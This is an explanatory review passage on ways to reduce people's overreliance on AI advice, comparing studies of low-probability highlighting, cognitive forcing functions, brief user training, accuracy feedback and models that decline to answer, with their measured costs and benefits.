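Bo and colleagues' highlighting shows how a detector can mislead. It marked words to which the model had given a low probability, using the strongest colour for those below about 37%. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about a fact, but it can also occur because several other words would have fit equally well. A false date that the model has learned thoroughly will have a high probability and stay unmarked.

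In the logic task, this highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14, so it seems to have made people warier of the advice in general. If 10 of 100 pieces of advice were wrong, people would accept about 2 fewer wrong pieces and 13 fewer right ones. People also took longer to read the highlighted advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful.

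### Making users answer first or wait

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make people think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, not a language model, identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. Results did not differ significantly among these last three designs, so the researchers combined them.

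When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% with a forcing design. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% with forcing. People without AI picked the right one 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

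Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when it was right. Forcing therefore passes the test, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the losses almost cancelled out the gains.

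Forcing also takes time and annoys people. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to every 100 answers. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), although their trust in the AI and wish to use it did not fall significantly. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses a design by user ratings might pick one that encourages overreliance.

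The benefit may also depend on the user. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing significantly raised the scores of people who enjoy effortful thought, from 2% to 11%. Other people's scores rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. These scores count only choices in which both the ingredient and its replacement were right. When only the ingredient had to be right, both groups improved by similar amounts.

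Answering a question before seeing a model's advice is not enough by itself to make people reject wrong answers. All participants in Bo and colleagues' study answered first, but those who got ordinary advice still switched to the model's answer 56% of the time when it was wrong and differed from their own.

Withholding the model's final answer makes users do more work, because they have to follow the argument to its conclusion. When people in the jar task had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, the share who moved their estimate toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved toward good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they took on their first estimate, these people also spent almost twice as long on the advice as people who saw the answer. Some may have ignored the advice because using it was too much trouble.

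### Training users

Training could teach people which tasks a model does badly and how to check its work. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, gave 76 people a three-minute lesson on thinking for themselves before using AI and checking important information against independent sources. Another 75 people had a lesson of the same length on ordinary computer security. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%.

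The lesson took very little time, but the quiz can't show whether the lesson made people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The questions covered situations such as suspicious emails and employee surveillance, and Aydin scored some answers by how well they applied the lesson's principles. Someone who had learned only to choose the most cautious option might have done well. The quiz also didn't test whether people still remembered the lesson a week later.

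Some evidence suggests that knowledge about chatbots helps. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong, and were not significantly less accurate when it was right. But they agreed with its wrong answers about as often as others did, so they may have been better at finding the right answer once they rejected the chatbot's. People who know such terms may also differ from others in education or experience.

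Longer training may not be enough, since planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan after their 20-hour course. People can learn from a course that a model makes mistakes and still fail to recognize a plausible one.

### Prompt feedback

Feedback helps by showing users a model's actual record of right and wrong answers, which they otherwise see only in part. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, feedback and payment together led people to reject about twice as many wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones, which is one of the best results for any remedy.

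Feedback can also increase overreliance. In Jones and colleagues' study, confirming a model's successes made students more likely to follow its first mistake. Feedback also requires someone to find out the right answers. Programmers can do this easily by running tests, but an analyst would have to look up a sample of the model's figures. If 5% of the figures are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain one error on average, but has a 36% chance of containing none. Checking the sample takes 40 minutes at two minutes per figure. An analyst who finds no errors can conclude that the model is probably not wrong half the time, but not that it is always right.

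Sampling is more useful if the analyst keeps a separate record for each kind of task, because a model that copies figures accurately may still invent sources. The sample should also be random, because an analyst who checks only the figures that seem odd will miss the plausible errors.

### Models that decline to answer

A model that declines to answer when it is unsure keeps some wrong answers from reaching users. Users don't have to catch those errors themselves, but the model will also withhold some answers that would have been right.

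In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, lowering the error rate from 25% to 5% removed 20 or slightly more wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 39 right ones. This passes the test because it removed at least 80% of the wrong answers but only about half of the right ones.

If a model's confidence better matched its accuracy, it would withhold fewer correct answers, but it would still give wrong answers when its confidence was high.

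These figures measure what the model withholds but don't cover what people do when it declines to answer. The withheld answers in Bo and colleagues' study don't show this either, because the model still gave arguments for a particular answer. People might look the answer up, guess, or ask another model that declines less often.

Guessing can be better than following bad advice, as it was in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments. If people reacted to "I don't know" as they did to having no advice, a model that said this instead of giving bad advice would have helped them more.
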